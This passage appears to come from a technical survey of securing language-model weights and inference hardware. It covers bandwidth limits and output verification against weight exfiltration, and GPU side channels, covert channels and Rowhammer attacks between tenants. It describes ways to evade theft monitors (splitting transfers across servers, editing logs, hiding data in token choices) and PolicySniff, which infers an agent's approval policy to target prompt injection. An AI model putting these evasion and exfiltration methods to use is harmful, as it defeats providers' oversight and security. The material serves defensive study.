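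It is unclear how well this would work on a leading model. A larger model in the same study, compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight and retrained much less, fell from 70.5% to 48.5%. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a model with 70 billion weights could shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely they could restore its weights and did not test whether the restored model worked. Many providers already serve their models at one byte per weight or less, so a thief would gain less by compressing them further.

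Compression matters because a slow transfer gives the provider more chances to notice it. If the provider has a probability $p$ of discovering the theft on any given day, the chance that a theft lasting $T$ days succeeds is

$$(1-p)^T.$$

With a 5% chance of discovery each day, a 93-day transfer succeeds less than 1% of the time, but a 6.7-day transfer succeeds 71% of the time. If the daily chance is 0.1%, as Brown and colleagues assume, even the 93-day transfer succeeds 91% of the time. A bandwidth limit therefore gives little protection unless someone is also monitoring for theft.

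An attacker can get around a limit on each server's outbound traffic by splitting the weights across many servers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server may send 1 megabit per second, together they can send a terabyte in about 13 minutes. The provider must therefore limit the total traffic leaving the data centre, but that limit has to rise with the number of customers. If 10,000 servers each need 0.32 megabits per second for ordinary answers, the limit must be at least 3,200 megabits per second, which is enough to send a terabyte in 42 minutes. With Redwood Research's optimistic estimate of compression, the servers would need a combined 10 megabits per second, and the same theft would take nine days.

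### What laboratories have adopted

In May 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary" controls on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, its security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic also requires two people to authorise access to weights and allows only approved programs to run on employees' devices. These are among more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

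The announcement gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic described low limits as a goal and expected eventually to make it very hard for attackers to complete a theft before being detected, even if they had compromised much of its systems. The work had already required the company to find out what data was leaving its internal systems and why, which improved its ability to detect other intrusions.

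Thiergart and colleagues proposed a stricter design in their March 2026 draft standard. Systems with direct access to the weights would sit in enclosures that physically cap outbound bandwidth, so the cap would hold even if other defences failed. Anyone who needed to move more data would have to carry it out on encrypted storage devices. They acknowledge that this design could make training one model across several sites infeasible. They thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but the standard is a proposal for 2028 or 2029 and does not describe what either company has built. It covers internal use on a network with no outside connections, so it does not solve the problem of a public API.

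### Checking answers against a trusted copy

A text service's outgoing traffic should consist of answers, so a provider can inspect it and block anything in another format. An attacker who controls the serving software could still hide data in the model's choice of words. Brown and colleagues assume that at most a tenth of the bits in an answer can carry hidden data. At that rate, a 93-day transfer would take two and a half years. On a busy service with a much higher limit, the attacker could still finish quickly.

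Rinberg and colleagues therefore propose checking whether the served answers are the ones the model should have produced. The API server records each prompt, its answer and the seed that fixed the model's random choices. A separate server with a trusted copy of the model then checks a secret random sample of these records. It can process the prompt and answer together in a single prefill pass, which shows which token the model should have chosen at each position, given the seed, and takes much less compute than generating the answer again.

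An honest server's output sometimes differs from the trusted copy's. GPUs round their results, and batch size can change the order in which they add numbers. If two tokens are almost tied, the resulting difference may be enough to reverse their order. Rinberg and colleagues allow for this by estimating how plausible each token is given the recorded seed. They classify a token as dangerous if it is implausible by this measure and also ranks low among the model's candidates.

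By one calculation, the check limits undetected leakage from an open model with 30 billion weights to less than 0.5% of the information the traffic could otherwise carry, so stealing the weights would take more than 200 times as long. For a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, that would be over 200 days instead of one.

The published false positive rate is ambiguous. The paper's abstract gives less than $10^{-2}$, or 1%, but its list of contributions gives $10^{-2}$ per cent, or 0.01%. The difference matters because the check classifies individual tokens. If errors were independent, a rate of 1% would produce at least one false alarm in 99% of 500-token answers, while a rate of 0.01% would do so in about 5%.

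Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a simple policy that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. Across 250 answers, it flagged at least 98.4% of harmless streams and caught none of the attacks by an attacker who did not know the seed. They chose this policy themselves because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how a provider should combine results from many tokens.

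Their alternative accumulates evidence over many answers. Even harmless answers often contain a mismatch, so the test gives special attention to mismatches where the prescribed token had a clear lead. The evidence $E$ starts at 1, and each answer changes it as follows:

$$E_{\text{new}}=E_{\text{old}}\times\bigl(1+\lambda(A-q)\bigr).$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, $q$ is a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers contain one, and $\lambda$ determines how much each answer counts. With $q=10\%$ and $\lambda=2$, a suspicious answer multiplies the evidence by 2.8 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. For harmless traffic, the average multiplier is 1. If an attack raises the share of suspicious answers to 40%, the evidence typically passes 200 after about 19 answers, and the provider receives an alarm.

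The full test averages seven such calculations, each with a different definition of a clear lead. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1% if the prompts, model and serving software stay similar to those used for calibration. A provider that updates its serving software may therefore have to recalibrate the test.

In simulations on four models, the test caught every attack by an attacker who did not know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knew the seed could hide among the mismatches that honest servers produce. On one model, the test caught all such attacks at 0.026 bits per token but only 5.6% at 0.010. On another, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

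### Slow leaks, administrators and altered logs

At 0.03 bits per token, the company's single server would need about 340 years to leak its 400-gigabyte model, but 1,000 servers would need about four months. The model may have lost much of its value by then. A 32-byte decryption key would fit in about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Bandwidth limits also don't protect design ideas, and RAND notes that an outsider could pick up some of these from a visible screen.

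An administrator with permission to deploy the model can make a theft look like ordinary work by setting up a new server, letting it load the weights and copying them from there. The log then contains a matching deployment for every read of the weights. Two-person authorisation helps only if the second person checks why the server is needed. An administrator can also carry the weights out on a storage drive, which no network monitor would record. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require two people to be present in areas where staff can reach protected systems.

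An intruder with enough access can delete or change the log. Providers can make this harder by sending log entries immediately to a system that storage administrators cannot edit. They can also compare the log with independent measurements. If the storage log shows one 400-gigabyte read but the network equipment counted 800 gigabytes leaving storage, someone may have removed an entry. For traffic that leaves the building, Redwood Research suggests splitting the signal in the fibre-optic cables and sending it to several separate monitors, some made with different hardware. Output verification also needs a trustworthy log, and it can miss data hidden by an attacker who can predict which answers the provider will check.

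Some attackers do not need to move the weights. Redwood Research points out that an intruder could run the model inside the data centre without the provider's monitoring. Jain and colleagues describe attackers who could bypass storage by reading the weights from GPU memory through neighbouring hardware or intercepting them on the connection between the processor and the GPU. The storage log would then show only the original, legitimate load.

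## Leaks between tenants on one accelerator

Someone can spy on a model by running a program on the same GPU, without opening the model's stored files or sending it a query. Suppose the stranger in the running example rents part of a GPU that already runs someone's model, instead of two spare GPUs. His program cannot read the model's memory, but it competes with the model for parts of the chip, which causes delays. These delays can reveal which model is running, how long its answers are and sometimes how its owner has configured it.

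Providers put several tenants on one GPU because the hardware is expensive and a small workload would leave much of it idle. A model that fills two GPUs leaves little capacity to rent out, so sharing mostly affects smaller models.

### Four ways to share a GPU

By default, programs share an NVIDIA GPU through time slicing, in which a hardware scheduler gives one program the whole GPU for a short time and then switches to the next. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) explains that this wastes capacity when a program needs only a fraction of the GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) avoids the waste by running several programs at once, but Wang and Oswald consider it unsuitable for separate tenants because it does not fully separate their memory addresses.

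A virtual GPU (vGPU) gives each virtual machine its own driver, the software that controls the GPU, and its own memory addresses. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) goes further and divides the hardware. On an H100, it can create up to seven partitions, each with its own processors, memory and share of the level-2 cache, which otherwise serves the whole chip.

The table also includes address-translation buffers. These small stores hold recent translations between the addresses a program uses and physical locations in memory.

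| Resource | Time slicing | MPS | vGPU without MIG | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Whole GPU, in turns | Common, used at once | Whole GPU, in turns | Divided |
| Level-2 cache | Common | Common | Common | Divided |
| Address-translation buffers | Common | Common | Common | Last level common on the A100's generation; NVIDIA says it has closed this leak on the H100's |
| Memory | Common chips, separate addresses | Common chips, incomplete separation of addresses | Common chips, separate addresses | Separate memory channels |
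| Driver | Common | Common | One per virtual machine, with a common manager on the host | Common between containers; one per virtual machine if combined with vGPU |

Even MIG partitions share some components, including the power supply and the link to the host. If a provider assigns partitions through containers, which are lighter than virtual machines, the tenants also share a driver.

### How contention reveals activity

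When one tenant heavily uses a cache or any other shared resource, another tenant's operations take longer. An attacker who times a small operation thousands of times a second gets a trace of the neighbour's activity.

Language models leave recognisable traces because they run as a long series of kernels, the jobs that a program sends to the GPU. A model runs a few long kernels during prefill, then many short ones for every token during decode. Models with different designs also launch kernels in different timing patterns.

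To interpret a trace, the attacker runs a list of candidate models on similar hardware and trains a classifier on their traces. The classifier then picks the candidate whose traces best match the victim's. A classifier that is right 94% of the time on a list of 20 models does far better than guessing, which would be right 5% of the time, but it cannot identify a model that isn't on the list. Most of the results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's identifications that are correct with the share of each candidate's traces that it correctly identifies. F1 scores are close to accuracy when every candidate appears equally often.

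### Earlier leaks and fixes

Some early attacks read the GPU's performance counters instead of timing operations. In 2018, researchers used these counters to recognise websites and recover keystroke timing, and NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to privileged users. Kim and colleagues describe a later attack that got round this restriction by installing an older driver in a virtual machine.

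Data left in memory can also leak between tenants. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf showed that one program could reconstruct a language model's responses from data the model had left in local memory, a small scratch area inside the GPU. The flaw affected some AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination GPUs but not NVIDIA's, and the affected manufacturers released fixes for some products. Clearing the memory before another program can use it stops this kind of leak. Leaks through contention are harder to prevent because contention arises whenever two tenants use the same resource.

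MIG was supposed to remove most contention, but in 2023 researchers found that partitions on the A100's generation still shared an address-translation buffer. An attacker could use it to identify a neighbour's image-recognition model, though only while the model was loading. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA says it has mitigated this leak on its next generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. The problem persists in some other forms of sharing. In 2026, Jin, Guo and Zhang used the same type of buffer for the first side-channel attacks between virtual machines on virtual GPUs.

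Dividing a resource also does not prevent leaks if something else connects the parts. *Veiled Pathways* (2024) used changes in the GPU's memory clock frequency to create channels between MIG partitions, even though each partition had its own memory.

### Measuring a neighbour's turns

Kim and colleagues found that time slicing itself leaks information. NVIDIA's scheduler limits the length of each program's turn, but a program with little to do may finish early. To measure a neighbour's turns, the attacker runs an empty loop that takes slightly longer than the limit, so the GPU has to interrupt the loop and run the neighbour's program before the loop can finish.

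Suppose the limit is 2 milliseconds and the loop takes 2.5 milliseconds when it runs alone. If the loop later takes 4.1 milliseconds, the neighbour ran for 1.6 milliseconds in between. The attacker needs no access to performance counters and puts almost no load on the caches or memory.

Kim and colleagues tested this on three consumer GPUs, the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090, while a neighbour trained one of 20 image-recognition models. Their classifier identified the model with an average F1 score of 94.4%. The score hardly changed when the neighbour trained on pictures the attacker had never used. The same method was 92% accurate at identifying which of 200 websites a Chrome browser was displaying, or 94% with MPS switched on.

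Other programs on the GPU made the attack less reliable. When the number of background programs was the same as during the attacker's preparation, the average score fell to 86%. When the number differed, the score averaged 68% and fell as low as 50%. A busy server whose load keeps changing would therefore be harder to attack than a quiet one.

A provider could give every tenant turns of equal length, so that the length of a turn reveals nothing, or put tenants in separate MIG partitions. Removing precise clocks would probably not be enough. Kim and colleagues expect attackers to find other ways to measure time, and *Memory DisOrder* (2026) describes a side channel that works without a timer.

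### Inferring an agent's approval policy

*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses the time-slicing measurement to learn whether an AI agent has been told to ask for approval before important actions, which is more specific than the name of a model. Agents use tools to delete files, send messages or take other actions, and an operator may instruct them to go ahead without asking. Someone who plans to plant malicious instructions in a web page would like to know which agents have been given that instruction.

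The agent in the experiments ran on a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks (experts) and uses only a few for each token. The approval policy was at the start of the prompt, and the server had processed and stored that part before the attacker started measuring. The remaining text was identical under both policies.

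The stored policy still influenced how the model processed the later text, and therefore which experts it used. The serving software ran each selected expert separately, so the choice of experts changed how long the GPU took. The attacker measured the GPU time for both policies on the same task, then checked which measurement was closer to the victim's.

In the main test, on an NVIDIA A100, the attacker identified the policy 94.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacker was still right 88.8% of the time on tasks where both policies led to the same decision and watching what the agent did would have revealed nothing.

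The attack is much harder outside the laboratory. The attacker had to know the wording of both possible policies, the exact task and the order of the requests. The attack also required that no third tenant be active. The measurements raised the agent's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which its operator would probably notice. Longer pauses between measurements reduced the response time to 3.8 seconds but lowered accuracy to 62.5%.

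The attack also required the victim and attacker to share an undivided GPU or a MIG partition. A program in a neighbouring partition detected no activity. MIG therefore protects an agent from this attack as long as the agent's operator lets no one else use its partition.

Software changes can also help. Fu and colleagues moved the approval rule out of the prompt and into a separate program that checked the model's proposed action afterwards. The model then received identical text under both policies, and the classifier did no better than chance. This worked for a fixed set of actions, with the authorisation for each already available to the program. For an agent that browses the web and writes its own code, the program would need a reliable way to determine what each proposed action does.

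### Memory barriers across MIG partitions

Gu and colleagues looked for leaks in the part of MIG that should be safest, the divided level-2 cache. They confirmed that one partition cannot push another's data out of the cache, but found that memory barriers in one partition slow down certain reads in another. A memory barrier makes a program's earlier memory operations take effect before its later ones.

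On the H100, launching a kernel triggers memory barriers. A single run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launched about 19,000 kernels. Repeated launches made reads in another partition take only about 0.7% longer, but timings from one type of read instruction varied so little that the difference was clear.

Gu and colleagues used these delays to identify which of 20 language models the victim was running, with an F1 score of 94.3%. They also estimated the length of GPT-Neo's answers from how long decoding took. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, they got the exact number of tokens right 97.4% of the time. Lengths can be a clue to what someone is using a model for. Summarising, for example, usually involves a long prompt and a short answer.

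In these tests, the victim handled one request at a time. If a server processes the clinic's and the law firm's requests in the same batch, an attacker may see that one answer ended after 40 tokens and another after 90, but not which customer received which answer. Large services batch requests this way, so the attack on answer lengths is more relevant to a small model that serves one customer from a MIG partition.

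Both attacks worked on the Hopper H100 and H200 GPUs but failed on the older A100 and A30, where launching a kernel does not trigger memory barriers. Two cooperating programs could still communicate on the older GPUs by triggering barriers deliberately. NVIDIA told Gu and colleagues that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate partitions more strongly and weaken the signal, but gave no details of any plans to fix Hopper. The DGX B300 server in the running example is a Blackwell system.

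A victim willing to pay for a second partition can hide its activity by issuing random barriers from there. It can also combine its kernels into fewer, longer ones, but this takes a lot of engineering, especially when the software relies on NVIDIA's closed libraries.

### PAGE404: page migration on the GH200

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, October 2026) reports two further leaks between MIG partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines a 72-core CPU with a Hopper GPU. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, but more slowly than its own, so the system moves frequently used data to the GPU.

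To decide what to move, the hardware counts how often the GPU reads each two-megabyte region of the processor's memory. When a count reaches 256, the hardware notifies the driver, which moves the most recently read 64-kilobyte page in that region. The GPU has only 256 counters, arranged in eight sets of 32. When a set is full, a newly tracked region takes over another region's counter, and the old count is lost.

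MIG does not divide these counters between partitions. Nazaraliyev and colleagues showed this by having a program in one partition read a page 254 times, then wait while a program in another partition read several hundred pages of its own. The first program then read its page twice more. Once the second program had read about 360 to 380 pages, the first program's page usually stayed where it was, because its counter had been reassigned to another region. The result was the same with MIG on or off.

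Two programs can turn this into a covert channel. For each bit, the receiver reads a page almost 256 times and waits. To send a 1, the sender reads enough pages to take over the counter. To send a 0, it does nothing. The receiver then completes its 256 reads and checks the page. If the page has moved, the bit is 0; otherwise, the bit is 1.

This channel carried 8,500 bits a second with an error rate of 1.5%. With two sets of counters, it carried 15,500 bits a second with an error rate of about 5%. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used a modified driver to work out how the counters were arranged, but the channel works without that driver. The two programs can find suitable pages within the 512-megabyte blocks of memory available to ordinary users.

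The other leak comes from the driver the partitions share. When one tenant launches a program or allocates memory, the driver takes longer to move another tenant's pages. Two cooperating programs used this delay to communicate at 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, but only about half of their attempts succeeded.

An attacker can also exploit both leaks without the victim's cooperation:

| Victim's workload | Source of the leak | Candidates | F1 score |
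|---|---|---|---|
| GPU sample programs | Driver delays | 25 | 93.6% |
| Language models | Driver delays | 20 | 93.7% |
| Programs on the conventional processor | Driver delays | 25 | 89.0% |
| Small GPU benchmarks | Counters | 10 | 94.5% |

The benchmarks in the last row normally keep their data elsewhere, so Nazaraliyev and colleagues modified them to use the processor's memory. The result for programs on the conventional processor is surprising because they did not use the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute this result to a lock that the driver needs before it can move a page. But they describe a conflict between threads of the same process, which does not fully explain how one tenant's program would delay another's.

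The language-model result held up fairly well on a different machine. A classifier trained on a GH200 at the research facility CloudLab identified models on another GH200 at the cloud provider Lambda 72% of the time. That classifier relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, so an attacker who arrived after loading might have to wait for the next restart.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues also estimated the total number of tokens in a model's prompt and answer, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They tested this with 20 short prompts on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They call this estimating prompt length, but the prompts had 8 to 18 tokens and the answers 9 to 128, so the estimate mainly reflects the length of the answer.

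The test was also easier than spying on a hosted model. It involved one request at a time, and the attacker seems to have practised on the same 20 prompts. The attacker found the end of each answer from the activity of the victim's program shutting down. A hosted model stays loaded between requests, so that signal would be missing.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, saying that the leaked information is coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the fast connection between the GPU and the processor. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't require tenants to share the physical link, because contention in the driver is enough to cause delays.

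NVIDIA's description fits most of the side-channel results, which reveal a model's name or an approximate length, but not the covert channel, which can carry any data the sender chooses. The risk depends mainly on how providers rent out the GH200, because customers in separate MIG partitions of one module are exposed to this attack, while a customer who has the whole module is safe from it.

To fix the problem properly, NVIDIA would have to divide the counters between partitions and separate the tenants' use of the driver. Virtual GPUs provide separate drivers, but NVIDIA does not support them on Arm processors like the one in the GH200. Virtual GPUs may not be enough even where they are supported. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite another 2026 attack, *MIGraine*, which exposed leaks between MIG partitions even when each belonged to a separate virtual GPU.

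### Channel rates and the size of a model

Errors reduce the amount of useful data that a covert channel can carry. If a channel sends $R$ bits a second and a share $e$ of them arrive wrong, its capacity is

$$C=R\left(1+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)\right).$$

For the single-set channel in *PAGE404*, this gives about 7,500 useful bits a second instead of 8,500. The estimate is rough because the formula assumes that errors only change bits, but some bits may also go missing. The peak of 1,570 bits a second that Gu and colleagues reported for memory barriers already includes this correction.

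The table uses the published rates. It includes a much slower channel that Fu and colleagues built between two MIG partitions of an A100. The sender alternated between computing and idling for half a second at a time, and the receiver read the whole board's power consumption.

| Channel | Bits per second | 32-byte key | Prompt of 1,000 tokens | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board power | 2 | 2 minutes | 4.4 hours | 127,000 years |
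| Memory barriers | 1,570 | 0.16 seconds | 20 seconds | 160 years |
| Migration counters, one set | 8,500 | 0.03 seconds | 4 seconds | 30 years |
| Migration counters, two sets | 15,500 | 0.02 seconds | 2 seconds | 16 years |

All these times apply only if the attacker already has malicious code inside the victim's software to act as the sender. Without that code, the attacker can learn only what affects the victim's timing, such as the number of tokens and the choice of experts. The exact value of each weight has little or no effect on timing, so the attacker can learn facts about a model's design and use but has no practical way to copy its weights through these delays.

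Splitting the weights across GPUs helps the attacker here, as it does against bandwidth limits. At 8,500 bits a second each, 1,000 GPUs would leak the terabyte in 11 days. But the attacker would need a sender and a receiver on every GPU, so keys and prompts remain more realistic targets.

### Flipping bits in a neighbour's memory

A neighbour can also corrupt a model's data using a technique called Rowhammer, which in some cases leads to direct access to memory. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. If a program activates one row very rapidly, charge can leak from the rows beside it until a bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The chip restores the charges many times a second, so the attacker has to activate the row enough times to flip a bit before the next refresh.

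*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) presented the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. GPU memory responds slowly, which limits how fast a single thread can activate a row. The attack therefore used many threads in parallel and reached nearly 500,000 activations per refresh period, about five times as many as a simple single-threaded attack.

The attack produced only eight bit flips, but one flip in the right place can ruin a model. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format, in which five bits set the number's scale. Changing the most significant of these bits from 0 to 1 usually multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Across five image-recognition models, a single flip reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%.

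The attack requires the two tenants' data to be in the same memory bank, a section of a memory chip, which can happen with time slicing. MIG should prevent a tenant from reaching another's rows because it gives each partition its own memory channels, but the A6000 does not offer MIG. Lin and colleagues also assumed that error correction was off. Error correction stores extra bits so the memory can repair small errors, but it somewhat reduces speed and capacity, and some cloud providers let customers disable it.

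Researchers have since built much more dangerous attacks, including three from this year called GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge (The Hacker News, 2026). GPUBreach flips bits in the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which memory each program may use. An ordinary program can then read and change any data in GPU memory. The program can also take control of the whole server by exploiting bugs in NVIDIA's driver.

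An attacker who has changed the page tables can read memory directly and does not need a slow timing channel, which undermines the estimate of 30 years for a terabyte. According to Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*, the researchers extracted cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model. They also reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to zero by changing one instruction in a math library, without altering the weights.

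The IOMMU is a common hardware safeguard that restricts which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, GeForge takes over the server only if the IOMMU is off, and GDDRHammer does not obtain administrator access. However, in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), a GDDRHammer co-author claims that the attack allows full access to the processor's memory and "complete compromise of the machine". GDDRHammer also needs the IOMMU to be off, which is the default on many machines. The GPUBreach attack works even with the IOMMU on.

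Error correction no longer guarantees safety either. *GPUThor* (2026), cited by Nazaraliyev and colleagues, causes exploitable bit flips on GPUs with error correction switched on. NVIDIA responded that it might update its security advice. Google paid the GPUBreach researchers a $600 reward, which heise online takes as a sign that Google does not consider the danger great.

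## Leaks between tenants on separate accelerators in one server

A provider that rents out only whole GPUs avoids contention inside the chip. Each tenant has its own processors, caches and GPU memory, so the leaks that Nazaraliyev and colleagues found between MIG partitions do not arise. In the running example, the stranger has two spare GPUs and the company's model runs on the other six. His programs still share much of the server with the model:

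| Shared part | What it does | How one tenant can notice another |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-to-GPU links, such as NVLink | Carry data directly between GPUs | Transfers slow down when the link is busy |
| PCIe switches | Connect several devices to the processor through one link | Data from one device waits behind data from another |
| IOMMU | Translates the addresses a device uses into physical locations in the host's memory | One device's translations push another's out of a small cache |
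| Memory controller | Handles reads and writes to the host's memory | Reads take longer when other traffic is waiting |

### GPU-to-GPU links

A model that spans several GPUs needs fast links between them. Its programs either copy data across the links or read another GPU's memory directly, and the traffic pattern varies by program.

*Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari et al., 2022) presented the first cache attack from one GPU to another, on an NVIDIA DGX-1 server with eight GPUs. The paper showed that when a GPU reads another GPU's memory over NVLink, the data goes into the level-2 cache of the GPU that owns the memory. An attacker can therefore reserve memory on the victim's GPU and spy on its cache from another GPU.

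Two cooperating programs used this cache to send 3.95 megabytes a second with an error rate of 1.3%. At that speed, sending a terabyte of weights would take about three days, compared with years over the channels between MIG partitions. Dutta and colleagues also identified the application running on the other GPU and worked out the number of neurons in one layer of a neural network. However, the attacker needs permission to reserve memory on the victim's GPU, and a cloud provider has no reason to give another tenant that permission.

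Later attacks measured congestion on the link itself. Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Bridge*, connected two V100 GPUs by NVLink. The sender copied 1.25 megabytes across the link to send a 1 and did nothing to send a 0. The receiver repeatedly copied 256 bytes the other way, which took about 28,000 clock cycles on a quiet link and 68,000 on a busy one. The channel carried 45,500 bits a second with a 3.2% error rate. Four molecular-simulation programs also left visibly different traces, although Zhang and colleagues had not yet trained a classifier to tell them apart.

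*NVBleed* (March 2025), by much the same group, showed that an attacker could measure the delays and also read performance counters that recorded traffic on the links. The covert channel carried more than 70,000 bits a second. The leak also occurred between virtual machines on Google Cloud, so giving each tenant a separate virtual machine did not prevent it. A provider can restrict access to the counters, but the attacker can still measure the delays.

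The most direct remedy is to stop tenants from sharing links. According to NVIDIA's guide to its Fabric Manager software, a provider that assigns hardware directly to virtual machines (VMs) on an H100 or B200 server can give each VM either all eight GPUs or just one. If a VM gets one GPU, the provider must switch off that GPU's NVLinks. The one-GPU option would not suit the company, whose model needs two GPUs per copy.

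The guide instead recommends having a separate management machine control the switches that connect the GPUs. This machine divides the GPUs into partitions and programs the switches to deny access to any GPU outside a tenant's partition. The company could then keep its pairs of GPUs connected, and the stranger could not send data to them. The partitions may still use the same switch chips, so one tenant's traffic might affect another's timing even when access is blocked.

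NVIDIA's larger rack systems also support partitions in which each link belongs to only one tenant. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* warns that these partitions do not isolate other networks or storage. Red Hat's *Designing multitenant GPU infrastructure* cautions that assigning each tenant a whole GPU does not automatically isolate the links between GPUs, so a provider has to configure both the GPU assignment and the link isolation.

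### The PCIe bus and the translation cache

With NVLink switched off, GPUs still exchange data with the host over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices. A processor has a limited number of PCIe connections, so large servers often use switches to let several devices share each one. If those devices together send more data than the connection can carry, some of it has to wait.

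Tan, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Probe*, used these delays to spy on a GPU that only the victim was using. From another machine, the attacker sent requests to a fast network card that shared a PCIe switch with the GPU and timed the replies. In the laboratory, the attack detected 99% of the victim's keystrokes and identified 96% of the web pages that the GPU displayed. The measurements could also reveal which machine-learning model the victim was training.

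Side, Yao and Zhang doubt in *LockedDown* that this layout is common, arguing that GPUs nearly always have their own direct connection to the processor. Their own attack uses contention between tenants of a single GPU. Their argument applies best to desktop computers, which have one or two GPUs. Tan and colleagues describe a server with eight GPUs, four fast drives and a network card, whose processor offers only three full-width connections. A provider can check which devices share a switch in its own servers.

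The IOMMU is another possible source of leaks. If two tenants' devices share its cache of recent translations, one tenant can spy on the other, as with the translation buffers inside a GPU. *IOTLB-SC* (2022) demonstrated this with a programmable chip and proposed reserving part of the cache for each tenant, but noted that current hardware and applications limited the attack. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025) describes DevIOus, a similar attack that can use GPUs and network cards. Devices with separate IOMMUs do not share a translation cache, so neither attack would work between them.

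### A timing channel through the host's memory

In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (November 2026), Song, Cao and colleagues reported a leak that needs no shared link or translation cache. They put an attacker and a victim on separate GPUs that used the same memory controller. The attacker needed no performance counters, access to the victim's API or special privileges.

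The attacker's program reserves a block of the host's memory and has its GPU read from it continuously. Each read returns the address of the next, so the reads cannot overlap, and the program times them with the GPU's clock. When the victim's GPU writes to the host's memory, the attacker's reads take slightly longer.

The delay depends mainly on how many different pages of memory the victim touches. Suppose the victim writes four gigabytes every second. If it keeps reusing the same few megabytes, the IOMMU already has the translations it needs in its cache. If it spreads the writes over hundreds of megabytes, the cache cannot hold all the translations, and the IOMMU must look up the missing ones in tables in the host's memory. These lookups go through the same memory controller as the attacker's reads.

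At four gigabytes a second, writes over a large area delayed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds more than writes over a small area. In five separate runs, this difference was enough to distinguish the two cases perfectly. The delay grew with the area until the victim was using about 24 megabytes, or roughly 6,000 pages of the usual four-kilobyte size, and then levelled off. Song and colleagues summarise the pattern as

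$$\text{delay}\approx k\cdot B\cdot f(F),$$

where $B$ is the rate at which the victim transfers data, $F$ is the amount of memory it touches, and $k$ is a constant. The function $f$ is close to zero for a small area, so even a very fast transfer causes little delay if it keeps reusing the same pages. Because $f$ levels off, the attacker cannot easily distinguish one large area from another. A classifier that had to choose among five sizes was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

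### How the researchers located the cause

Many parts of the server could delay the attacker's reads, so Song and colleagues ruled out possible causes one at a time. They first replaced the victim's GPU with an ordinary program on the processor. The delay still appeared, which ruled out a cause inside the victim's GPU, but only once the program's data outgrew the processor's 82.5-megabyte cache and had to come from main memory.

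They then tested address translation on a workstation whose two GPUs had separate IOMMUs. With translation on, the victim's activity delayed the reads by 70 to 79 nanoseconds. When they switched it off, the difference was −0.5 nanoseconds, which is indistinguishable from zero, and when they switched it back on, the delay returned to 70 nanoseconds. The channel therefore depends on the IOMMU, although switching off translation also changes other things about how a GPU reaches memory.

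The last test used a server with two processor sockets, each with its own memory controller. An idle read took 845 nanoseconds. A victim on the same controller as the attacker added 336 nanoseconds, while a victim on the other controller added 0.3. When the attacker moved to the second socket, the added delays were 381 and 0.3 nanoseconds, respectively. This is strong evidence that the tenants have to share a memory controller for this leak to occur.

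The evidence for the table lookups is weaker. Song and colleagues did not administer the two-socket server, so they could not switch off its IOMMU to check whether the cause was the same there. The channel also responds strongly only when the victim's GPU writes data to the host. Reads over an equally large area changed the attacker's timing by less than one nanosecond. A GPU needs translated addresses for both reads and writes, so table lookups alone do not explain the difference.

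### What the attacker learns about a language model

The attack works against models that keep sending data to the host's memory. This can happen when a model is too large for its GPU and the serving software stores part of it in the host's memory, which is called offloading. The company's model fits on two GPUs and doesn't need offloading, but a tenant running a large model on a single rented GPU may need it.

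The attacker's reads stay slow while such a model writes an answer and speed up again when the answer ends. From one run of the victim's software, the attacker measures how the length of these slow periods relates to the length of the answers, then uses that relation to estimate the length of each answer in a new run.

Song and colleagues use a rank correlation to report how well the attacker ordered answers by length, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation. The attack reached about 0.99 when it separated the requests correctly. This does not mean it recovered 99% of the exact lengths.

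The attacker could also infer whether the model had refused a request, because refusals are often shorter than answers. The measure for this test is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of refusals and the percentage of answers that the attacker identifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

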